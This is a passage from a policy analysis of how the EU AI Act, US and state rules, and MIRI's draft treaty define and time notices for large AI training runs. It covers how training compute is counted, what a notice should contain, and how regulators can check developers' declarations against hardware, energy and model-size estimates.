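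On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. None of this enforcement is known to have involved a late or missing notice, and there is no public record of a fine against a model provider. The Commission seems to be using its new powers mainly to examine models and companies it already knows about.

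The AI Office is also small for the work it has to do. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Judging a request for an exception or evaluating a model takes far more staff time than recording a two-line notice.

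### The dispute over the threshold

In April 2026, Bertuzzi described the 10²⁵ threshold as a relic of 2023 in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, and expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. Erben and colleagues, whose study the Commission ordered, want it raised to 10²⁶.

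The Commission replies that it is monitoring the technology and can change the threshold through a delegated act, which the AI Act lets it adopt without a new law. But it has been slow to use this power. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but it had not committed to a change by April and does not appear to have made one by December.

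The same priority list put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ without that work, it would have to find and designate any dangerous model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ case by case. It would also lose early notice of those runs, since providers below the threshold do not have to report them.

Much of this difficulty arises because the Act uses one threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, to trigger both a brief notice and a set of much more expensive safety duties. The EU could keep that threshold for notices and apply the safety duties only above a higher one, so that the AI Office still heard about the smaller runs but spent its time on the largest. A delegated act can move the existing threshold, but creating a second one would probably require amending the Act.

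## What counts as one training run

Whether a developer has to notify anyone depends on which computation the law adds together. This mattered little while pre-training took nearly all of a model's compute. Between 2018 and 2023, developers improved their models mainly by enlarging pre-training, and OpenAI scaled it up by a factor of a million from GPT-1 to GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Developers have since turned to long rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task many times.

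Synthetic data and distillation also complicate the count. Developers train new models on synthetic data, which is text generated by existing models. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger model's output, so some of the small model's ability comes from the compute used to train the larger one.

### How much compute the later stages take

Few laboratories publish how they split compute between pre-training and post-training. DeepSeek's figure of roughly 20 per cent for post-training dates from early 2025. More recently, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pre-training the underlying model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Digital Applied thinks the same is now true of the leading laboratories, but a specialised coding model is weak evidence for that.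 *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that the laboratories are concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning, while Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on this scaling thin. Post-training's share is clearly rising, but outsiders don't know by how much.

The answer also depends on whether the threshold is set in FLOP or in money. To estimate training costs, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time writing answers. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer that split its chip time equally between the two stages would perform only a third of its FLOP in reinforcement learning. A threshold in FLOP therefore gives this stage less weight than a threshold in money would.

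### One model under several rules

Suppose a developer plans to use 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training, 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, and 1 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data. No single stage exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, but the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶.

The American rule proposed in 2024 would have required a notice for "any AI model training run" above 10²⁶. It defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and gave examples from both pre-training and fine-tuning. This definition covers a very broad range of processes, but the text in the Federal Register doesn't specify whether two processes applied to the same model count as one run or two. The company would have to report if they count as one run, which totals at least 1.1 × 10²⁶, but not if they count as two, the larger of which is 8 × 10²⁵. Generating the synthetic data probably falls outside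 the definition on either reading, because a model doesn't learn while it generates text.

The EU's AI Act avoids the problem by counting "cumulative" compute. Its preamble includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total, and the European Commission's guidelines tell providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The developer would report 1.2 × 10²⁶. Since the European threshold is 10²⁵, pre-training alone would require a notice. The counting method would matter for a model trained with a tenth of the compute, because its stages of 8, 3 and 1 × 10²⁴ pass the threshold only when added together.

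The EU total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data only if the data is not publicly accessible. This includes compute for samples the developer discards. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also adds up stages. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the total "shall include" the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications". Pre-training and reinforcement learning in the example come to 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so the law covers it. The law doesn't mention synthetic data. If pre-training had used 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 8 × 10²⁵, the two stages would total 9.5 × 10²⁵,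 and coverage would depend on whether generating the synthetic data counts.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives the RAISE Act the same wording, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses it too. In all three states, a developer that crosses the threshold takes on other duties but does not have to give notice of the run itself. California and New York also cover a developer that has started training and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. If reinforcement learning would take a model over the threshold, a company that plans it from the outset is therefore a frontier developer as soon as pre-training begins, while a company that decides on it later becomes one only when it decides.

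MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* instead defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by learning or search. The draft is published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by two MIRI researchers. It would prohibit any run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Both training stages in the example far exceed their limits. Generating synthetic data adjusts no parameters, so it isn't a training run under this definition.

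The separate limit for post-training is useful at a smaller scale. If every stage were a hundred times smaller, pre-training of 8 × 10²³ would be below the main limit, but reinforcement learning of 3 × 10²³ would still be three times the post-training limit. The draft also treats any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, so nobody could resume such a model's pre-training under the looser limit. The draft doesn't say whether to add up repeated rounds of post-training. A developer could propose ten rounds of 9 × 10²² each, though the treaty body would have to approve every one.

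| Rule | What it adds together | Total in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed rule, 2024 | Unclear | 8 × 10²⁵ or 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Notice only if the stages form one run |
| EU AI Act | All stages, including private synthetic data | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Notice required |
| California, New York and Illinois | Pre-training and later training; synthetic data unclear | 1.1 or 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Model covered, but no notice of the run |
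| MIRI's draft treaty | Apparently nothing; each run has its own limit | 8 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ | Both runs prohibited |

### Failed runs, experiments and merged models

Developers run many small experiments before a large run, and some large runs fail. The Commission's guidelines do not count compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research or a failed attempt at making synthetic data. They also exclude safety testing and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade answers in reinforcement learning.

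The guidelines don't mention restarted runs. If a run crashes and the developer resumes from a saved copy, the compute that produced the copy clearly counts, since its results are still in the model. The compute used between that copy and the crash arguably doesn't. If a developer trains five full versions and keeps the best, it is less clear whether the compute for the other four counts. They could be failed experiments, or they could be like the 90 discarded samples, which count because the selection depended on them. MIRI's draft is stricter about large searches for the best training settings, which it treats as training runs whenever they update parameters.

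Developers can also merge models by averaging their parameters. Under the EU guidelines, the merged model's total includes the compute that went into each original model. Merging two unrelated models of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would produce one of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. If both were built from the same pre-trained model, it makes sense to count the shared pre-training compute once, though the guidelines don't state this explicitly. The state laws don't mention merging, so a developer would have to decide whether the merged model is a "material modification" of an earlier one.

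Distillation is the largest gap in the EU count. When a large model generates non-public training data for a small one, the provider must count the compute used to generate the data but can leave out the compute used to train the large model. The small model could therefore come close to the large model's abilities while its count stays well below 10²⁵ FLOP.

New York's original act covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). An early bill text from the New York State Senate counted a model as distilled only if it was smaller and had "similar or equivalent capabilities". The legislature dropped the distillation provision when it aligned the act with California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*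 (2026).

### When someone else modifies the model

Many companies build on models that others have trained. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if its changes are significant, and suggests counting them as significant if they took more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model in the example, that is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a model with systemic risk must itself notify the Commission.

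The Commission chose a ratio because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. It admits that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute. But the ratio can produce odd results. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another modifies it with 2.9 × 10²⁴ more. The total, 1.19 × 10²⁵, exceeds the European threshold of 10²⁵, but apparently neither company has to notify, because the first stayed below the threshold and the second used less than a third of the original compute. And if the original model took 10²⁷ FLOP, an outside company could use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to modify it, thirty times the European threshold, without becoming a provider under this test.

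A fixed limit would prevent the second result. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the California State Assembly. The Commission could combine the two approaches and apply whichever limit is lower.

SB 53 has no special rule for those who modify an existing model. Because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", a startup that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model seems to be outside the law. Illinois's definition is less clear. Under one amendment from the Illinois General Assembly, an unaffiliated person who modified a model was a frontier developer only if they met the definition for their own version, but the engrossed bill omits that clause.

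### Number formats and separate sites

Many chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. The EU guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its format, so switching to a faster format doesn't reduce a model's total compute. But a developer that calculates compute from chip time could report half the true figure if it uses the 16-bit peak speed for an 8-bit run.

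MIRI's draft counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number in 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Operations in 8-bit format therefore count in full, and operations more precise than 16-bit can each count as more than one. For example, if a 32-bit operation were worth two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10²³ such operations would count as 1.2 × 10²⁴ and exceed the treaty's main limit.

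Splitting training among several data centres does not change a model's cumulative total in the EU or the three states, because none of these rules mentions where training takes place. Splitting it among several companies is harder to handle. The EU guidelines usually treat the coordinator of a consortium as the provider, while New York and Illinois count a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person.

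Location matters more when a rule covers clusters of chips. The American proposal would have excluded sites with links slower than 300 gigabits per second. MIRI's draft would also count any chips that are "networked to perform workloads together", however slow the connection.

### How exact the estimate must be

The Commission allows a margin of 30 per cent of the reported figure, so the true value behind an honest estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁶ could be anywhere between 8.4 × 10²⁵ and 1.56 × 10²⁶. That whole range is above the present European threshold, but it falls on both sides of the 10²⁶ threshold that Erben and colleagues propose. The definitions in the American proposal and the state laws don't give a margin, so a company that estimates 9.5 × 10²⁵ has to judge for itself whether it is safely below the threshold.

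Reinforcement learning makes accuracy harder. The usual formula of six operations per parameter per token covers only the tokens on which the model trains. Writing an attempt takes about two more operations per parameter for each token, whether or not the developer then uses the attempt. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens and trains on half of them:

Writing: 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1 × 10¹³) = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

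Training: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The stage takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. A developer that counted only the training would underestimate this by 40 per cent, which is outside the Commission's margin. Measuring chip time avoids this mistake only if the developer measures utilisation for each stage instead of assuming the pre-training figure applies throughout.

### How many models pass each threshold

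The EU's lowest threshold is 10²³ FLOP. The Commission generally regards a model above it as general-purpose if the model produces language, images or video. When the guidelines came out in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. These models require an Article 52 notice only if they also count as having systemic risk.

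In April 2026, Bertuzzi forecast that tens more models would reach 10²⁵, the threshold for that notice, within months. Fewer models are at 10²⁶, and Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 by the start of 2027.

Such counts also depend on the definitions. An outsider who knew only the pre-training figure for the three-stage example would leave it out of the 10²⁶ group. As reinforcement learning grows, counts based mainly on pre-training will miss more models, and only developers can correct them.

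The counts will also keep rising as computing power grows. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate it increases tenfold in two and a half years, which equals the gap between the European and American thresholds.

### Choosing a better trigger

SB 53 requires California to review its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It directs the state's Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law applies to them. These are sensible tests for any notification rule, but no single trigger meets all of them.

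A trigger based on capability can't be applied before training, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. It can still cover a distilled model that took little compute, so the Commission's power to designate such models is worth keeping.

Spending is easier to forecast. New York's original act defined a frontier model as one that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. With Epoch AI's formula, the midpoint utilisation rates and an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the two training stages in the example would cost about $315 million. Reinforcement learning accounts for 27 per cent of their FLOP but 43 per cent of their cost, so a spending test better reflects the shift towards reinforcement learning. But if a model must meet both conditions, a run of fixed size will eventually fall below the spending threshold as computing gets cheaper.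 A separate bill from the Illinois General Assembly would cover a model that met either condition, so it would be harder to avoid.

The original New York act also defined large developers by their total spending on training frontier models. According to Cooley, the amended act instead uses annual revenue above $500 million, as California's does. Revenue is easy to check, but a startup with rich investors can train a very large model before it earns anything. A test based on total spending would identify such a company, and would almost certainly cover the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, about 30 times the cost of the example. A government could require every developer above a spending limit to report all its large runs, regardless of how the developer divides them into stages. Developers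 would still need to file a notice for each run, because the spending limit wouldn't show when one was about to start.

For those notices, cumulative counting is the best available method because a developer can't avoid it by dividing training into stages. Erben and colleagues recommend counting everything that directly updates a deployed model's parameters, with exceptions based on clear criteria. They warn that any definition gives developers an incentive to design around it, and the treatment of distillation shows how that could happen.

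A cumulative total can also keep growing after release, because developers continue to train their models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider's later work on a model counts as part of the same model. A provider that had given notice of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore add another 1.2 × 10²⁶ of reinforcement learning without the guidelines requiring a second notice. The Commission could require one whenever a provider plans to raise the total by more than a third, the proportion it already uses for modifications by others.

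## What a notice contains and how early it arrives

Once lawmakers have settled which training runs require a notice, they must decide what the developer has to report and by when. Each choice limits the other, because a developer knows far less about a run three months before it starts than on the day it ends.

### Eight things to report

Belfield lists eight kinds of information that a company could share before a large training run, some of it publicly and some only with its government.

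If a notice includes the expected start and end dates, the institutes that test models could have staff free when training finishes. Officials can use the expected compute to determine whether the run will cross a legal threshold. A developer chooses the start date and can estimate the compute fairly well. The end date is less certain, because machines fail and a developer may extend a run that is going well.

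A description of the training data gives some warning of specific dangers. If the data include many gene or protein sequences, for example, officials can plan to test the model's skill in biology. Belfield also proposes that companies explain how they guard against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples that make the model misbehave. A developer can describe most of its pre-training data before the run because it already has them, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own training material, which nobody can describe in detail beforehand.

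The company could also report how capable it expects the model to be, and whether the model might reach a level at which the company has promised extra safeguards. A government could use that warning to prepare its cyber defences before release, though such forecasts are often unreliable. The company can be more definite about its plan for monitoring the model during training, since it can decide in advance which tests to run and what results would make it stop, but it can report the test results only once the run is under way.

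For the computing cluster, Belfield's list covers the location, owner, total computing power and main energy source, all of which the developer knows in advance. Security agencies need the location to help protect the site, and the owner's name so they know whom to call if the developer rents its machines. The energy source is mainly useful for estimating emissions, so a notice about safety could leave it out.

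The last two items are the company's security measures and its arrangements for testing the finished model. The highest levels of security are hard for a company to reach alone, so details of its physical protection, staff vetting and cybersecurity would show a government where it needs help. The company would also name the internal teams and any outside organisations that will test the model, and state how many weeks they will have. It can plan this before the run, and officials can ask the testers afterwards whether they got the promised time.

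Belfield suggests comparing the dates, compute, amount of data and expected capability in a notice, since these should roughly agree. Officials can also use the cluster's size to check the compute figure. A 66-day run on 53,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation should take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so if a company reports such a run but gives half that figure, officials have a good reason to ask why. A dishonest company could still invent figures that agree.

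### What three sets of rules would collect

The table compares this list with the reporting rule the United States proposed in 2024, the EU rules, and MIRI's draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It. The EU column includes the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice.

| Item | What the developer has before the run | US proposal | EU | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
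| Dates | Firm start, estimated end | Activities planned within six months | Not required | Report due before the start; no dates listed |
| Compute | Estimate | Whether the run exceeds 10²⁶ | Estimate and method | Estimate |
| Data | Most of the pre-training data | Not listed, but officials could ask | Advised for providers seeking an exception | Supervised access to all data |
| Expected capability | Forecast | Not listed, but officials could ask | Forecast from providers seeking an exception; signatories estimate when they will reach the next level of risk | Not listed |
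| Monitoring during training | Plan | Not listed, but officials could ask | Signatories describe when they will test | Treaty body may monitor the run itself |
| Cluster | Known | Separate notice for large clusters | Not required | Separate declaration |
| Security | Known | Covered by follow-up questions | Signatories describe planned measures in general terms | Not listed |
| Testing of the finished model | Plan | Results, once available | Signatories report at release | Copies of the model on request |

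None of the three explicitly requires the expected end date, which testers most need for planning. The omission makes some sense in the American case, because a count of planned models is enough for one of the government's purposes. According to the proposal in the Federal Register, the government wanted to know how many companies were planning advanced models partly so that it could decide whether to stimulate their development for defence.

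MIRI's draft goes well beyond Belfield's list by requiring all the training code. The treaty body would have to decide whether to allow the run, so its staff would need to examine the methods in detail. An authority that only wants advance notice of a large model would not need the code, which is among the things a developer would least like to hand over.

The EU's Code of Practice contains the most developed request for a forecast. For each type of systemic risk, signatories define tiers, mainly by what a model can do. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions. The estimate appears in the company's general safety framework and doesn't refer to a particular run, so the AI Office may learn that a company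 expects a more dangerous model next year without learning which notice describes that model.

### How well developers can forecast capability

Forecasts of test scores have improved. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and tested them on twelve common benchmarks. They found that a simple formula described the scores well:

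−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, and C is the training compute. A and α are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each benchmark. Suppose a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP gets 50 per cent and one trained with 10²² gets 65 per cent. The left-hand side, using natural logarithms, falls from 0.69 to 0.43, a factor of 1.6. Another tenfold increase in compute should reduce it by the same factor, to 0.27, or a score of about 77 per cent.

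The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to smaller runs and predicting the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on a set of school mathematics problems. Errors of that size would be acceptable for many purposes, but the largest run used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, some 250 times less than the European threshold. The smaller and larger models also had the same mixture of data and the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

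Other results are less encouraging. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out that performance on some tasks levels off or gets worse as models grow. They trained a neural network to predict a model's later results from its earlier ones. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for a standard curve. Because this method relies on earlier results, it seems better suited to updating a forecast during a run than to making one beforehand.

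The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Krajewski and colleagues kept their training method fixed and changed only the scale, whereas a developer planning a new flagship model usually changes the data and the method as well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that models with the same prediction error have the same capabilities if their pre-training data are the same. Even then, it can be hard to know in advance what those capabilities are. They also warn that small errors grow when researchers extend a trend from small models to large ones. In their experiments, they found an accurate trend only after trying 256 combinations of training settings at each scale.

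Post-training adds more uncertainty. Studies cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that it can produce large differences between models trained with similar compute. Reinforcement learning may be predictable once it is under way. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 16,000 GPU-hours and fitted a curve to the first half of the run to predict the second. They report that their best training recipe scaled predictably, but some other recipes started well and then became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

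Dangerous capabilities are the hardest to forecast with these methods. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. If every small model fails completely at designing a pathogen, there is no curve to extend. A company can still make an informed guess about the large model, but should label it as a guess in the notice.

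A notice needs a later update that compares the forecast with the result. The company would report the compute it planned and the compute it used, its forecast scores and the actual ones, and any capability it hadn't expected. After several runs, officials would know how far to trust each company. If a company gives ranges that it thinks are 90 per cent likely to contain the result, and only half of them do, officials should widen the ranges in its next forecast themselves. Officials could also see whether a company regularly underestimates its results, which it has a reason to do if it wants to avoid attention.

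Officials shouldn't fine companies for honest errors in their estimates, or companies will give ranges too wide to be useful. The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses this by treating what companies tell the AI Office about future developments as "subject to change".

### From chip order to release

A frontier project usually begins when the developer buys or rents chips, often before it has settled on a model. The developer then experiments on smaller models. Lourie and colleagues note in a 2026 paper that experiments, rather than the final run, account for most of the cost of developing a model. Heavy research spending is still a poor sign that a large run is close. Epoch AI found that, of two Chinese developers, MiniMax put a larger share of its research and training compute into final runs than Z.ai did.

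Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows the rough size of the final run one to three months before it starts and settles the configuration by the last two weeks. According to Epoch AI, training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 for the largest language models and 1.2-fold a year since 2010 across all notable models.

Training runs probably have a maximum practical length of about nine months, because chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with newer ones. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach this limit around May 2027, which implies that they now last about seven months if they have kept lengthening at the same rate. The date is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range from August 2025 to September 2029. Many large runs are likely to be much shorter. After pre-training ends, the developer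 still has to complete post-training and safety tests before release.

A notice could be due at any of five points in such a project.

| Trigger | When it occurs | What the developer can report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or reserving chips | Often months before the run | Location, owner and capacity of the cluster | The chips may serve other purposes |
| Deciding to train | Perhaps one to three months before, sometimes days | Rough compute and dates | Outsiders can't easily date a decision |
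| Starting the run | First day | Settled configuration, estimated end date | No warning before training begins |
| Crossing the threshold | During the run | Measured compute so far | Timing depends on the threshold and the cluster |
| Ending the run | Last day | Actual compute, first test results | Too late to protect the run |

A purchase is easy to prove from invoices and contracts, but it is much weaker evidence of what the buyer will train. Belfield argued in January 2025 that a cluster drawing a gigawatt of power would make economic sense only for frontier training, because it would be larger than serving customers requires. This seems doubtful as a general rule, since a company can divide a large cluster among many jobs. A notice of purchase is still useful for protecting the site, because that takes longer to arrange than testing a model.

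Each new generation of training runs crosses a fixed compute threshold earlier in the run. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while the length of the runs has grown only 1.4-fold a year. Compute used per day must therefore have grown about 3.6-fold a year. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 66 days passes 10²⁵ FLOP after five and a half days and 10²⁶ after 55. If the next year's run follows both trends, it will pass the same thresholds after about a day and a half and 15 days. For the largest runs, a duty that begins at 10²⁵ FLOP will soon apply almost from the start of training.

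### A run decided on 20 April

Suppose a company decides on 20 April to carry out that 66-day run from 1 May to 5 July. It estimates the compute on the day it decides and files every notice as late as the rules allow.

| Rule | Latest notice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Notice two weeks before the start | 17 April | Deadline falls before the decision, so the start moves to 4 May |
| Notice within a business week of the decision | 27 April | Four days' warning |
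| EU duty to notify | 4 May | Notice arrives on day 4 of the run |
| Notice within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ | 20 May | Notice arrives on day 20 |
| US quarterly proposal | 15 July | Notice arrives ten days after the run ends |
| 30-day waiting period, with a filing on 20 April | 20 April | Start moves to 20 May |

The American result is partly bad luck. If the company had decided on 13 April, it would have had to report the run two days later, more than two weeks before the start. Fixed filing dates leave it to chance whether a report is due before a run begins. With a filing date about every 91 days, a company that decides 11 days before a run has roughly a one in eight chance that a date falls in between, and a company that decides 60 days ahead has about a two in three chance. In the April example, the company would still have to answer the bureau's questions after its notice, so the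 details might not arrive until late August.

The company's cluster would not have revealed the run either, because it was too small to require the separate notice in the American proposal. Its 53,000 chips have a combined peak of about 5.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, roughly half the proposed threshold.

In Europe, Article 52 gives the company two weeks from its estimate to send the notice. If the company had decided a few days earlier, the deadline would have fallen before training started. The first draft of the Code of Practice would have required notice two weeks before training, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A company that decided late would therefore have had to wait briefly before starting. The final version has no such deadline.

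The 30-day period resembles the one in MIRI's draft treaty, under which a run is approved if the treaty body doesn't respond within 30 days. Only the timing is comparable, because the draft would ban a run of this size. The treaty body could approve a smaller run sooner or extend its review any number of times, although a state could appeal against excessive delays.

In the example, the wait delays the run by 19 days. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 53,000 chips idle for that long would cost about $48 million, compared with about $168 million for the run itself. The company would presumably use most of the chips for other work, or file earlier next time.

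Filing earlier creates another problem if the report must include all the training code, as in MIRI's draft, because developers may still be deciding on the configuration. A company would have to finish its code a month in advance or submit a version it expects to change. A long waiting period therefore works better when the notice requires less detail.

### How early is early enough

An early notice is vague, and the developer may revise it several times or cancel the run. Officials could waste effort preparing for models that never get trained. A notice sent after the run is accurate but comes too late to protect the cluster or change the developer's plans.

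How much this matters depends on what the authority wants to do. Testers don't have to be ready until the end of the run, so in the April example a notice on 4 May still gives them 62 days. The same notice comes too late to check the cluster's security before training begins. Officials with the power to stop a run need to hear about it before it starts, in enough detail to make a decision.

For a duty that gives officials no such power, staged notices like those for nuclear plants would cover most of these needs. The company would file a short first notice with the planned compute, cluster and dates within a week of committing the chips to the run. By the first day of training, it would add the data description, the capability forecast and its plans for monitoring and testing, which it would know much better by then. A company that decides late could file both together. At the end of the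 run, the company would report how the results compared with the forecast.

This would produce some false alarms, but they would do little harm because a short notice doesn't commit officials to anything. Adding the dates and the location would make the EU's notice far more useful and add almost no burden.

### When the plan changes

A developer can change almost everything about a training run after it starts. Epoch AI thinks developers can even add newly bought chips partway through, with some engineering effort.

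Suppose that after 40 days the company in the example increases its computing power by half and extends the run by 30 days. It has already performed about 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and will perform another 1.53 × 10²⁶ in the remaining 56 days. The total is 2.26 × 10²⁶, nearly twice the figure in its notice, and the run now ends on 4 August.

Under the American proposal, the company would have reported such a change at the next quarterly date. In the EU, it apparently wouldn't need to file a second notice, so the AI Office could prepare a month too early, and for a model half the size of the actual one.

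MIRI's draft has the strictest rules on changes. The treaty body would approve a list of small modifications in advance, and the state would report any that the developer made. Without this list, engineers might have to wait for the body's approval every time they wanted to fix a fault. Larger changes would presumably need fresh approval. The body could also request checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and order a pause if it found worrying capabilities or behaviour.

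A duty to notify needs something less demanding. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice already have to run quick tests at chosen points in a model's development, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute. An authority could ask for a short update at one of these points, perhaps halfway through. In the original plan that would be 2 June, with 33 days to go, and the company would have far better evidence about the model than it had in April.

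Developers should report some changes promptly rather than wait for a scheduled update. These include a planned increase in compute of more than a third (in the example, to a total above 1.6 × 10²⁶), a move to another data centre, the addition of biological data, and a test result well above the forecast. Developers should also promptly report a decision to abandon the run, because testers may otherwise keep staff available for a model that no longer exists.

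## Checking a declaration against other evidence

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using 16,000 chips for 66 days. Officials need to know whether the run took place as described. They also need to know whether the chips did anything else, because a developer could report one run truthfully and omit another on the same cluster.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, make the same distinction. For declared computing, inspectors have to confirm that a model came from the training its developer describes and that it meets whatever rules apply to it. For undeclared computing, they have to account for how every known data centre's time was used and make sure nobody has a hidden one. A duty to notify sets no rules for the model itself, so officials who enforce only that duty can skip the compliance check on the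 model.

### Doing the sums

The cheapest check is to put the declared figures into the hardware formula, here for chips like the H100 at 40 per cent utilisation:

16,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (66 × 86,400) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The result matches the declaration. But if the data centre's power records show that the chips ran at this rate for 100 days, they performed about 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The declaration then leaves about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained, enough to train another model above the European threshold.

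There may be an innocent explanation, such as experiments, a failed run or answering customers' questions. These can't be distinguished from power records alone, so the developer would have to account for the other 34 days as well. The calculation also depends on utilisation. If the chips achieved 45 per cent of their peak instead of 40, they performed another 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP during the 66 days.

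Officials can compare the hardware figure with an estimate from the model's design. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the usual formula also gives 3.6 × 10²⁵. If the developer claimed only 5 trillion tokens, the formula would give 1.2 × 10²⁵, a third of the hardware figure. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a provider has broken the rules. Since honest estimates rarely differ by more than a factor of two, officials should start asking questions at much smaller gaps.

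Energy use gives a third estimate. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the declared run should use about 35 gigawatt-hours, and 100 days of the same work would use about 54. The EU's AI Act requires providers to document a model's compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office can request these figures, so it could make all three comparisons without new legal powers.

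Officials can also roughly estimate the compute used from the finished model's test scores, since larger runs tend to produce better models. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that developers claim are well below the threshold. However, a surprisingly good score is weak evidence of a false declaration, because better methods and distillation can produce strong models with little compute.

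All these checks catch mistakes and careless lies, but they are much less useful against a developer that plans its deception.

### Records from cloud companies

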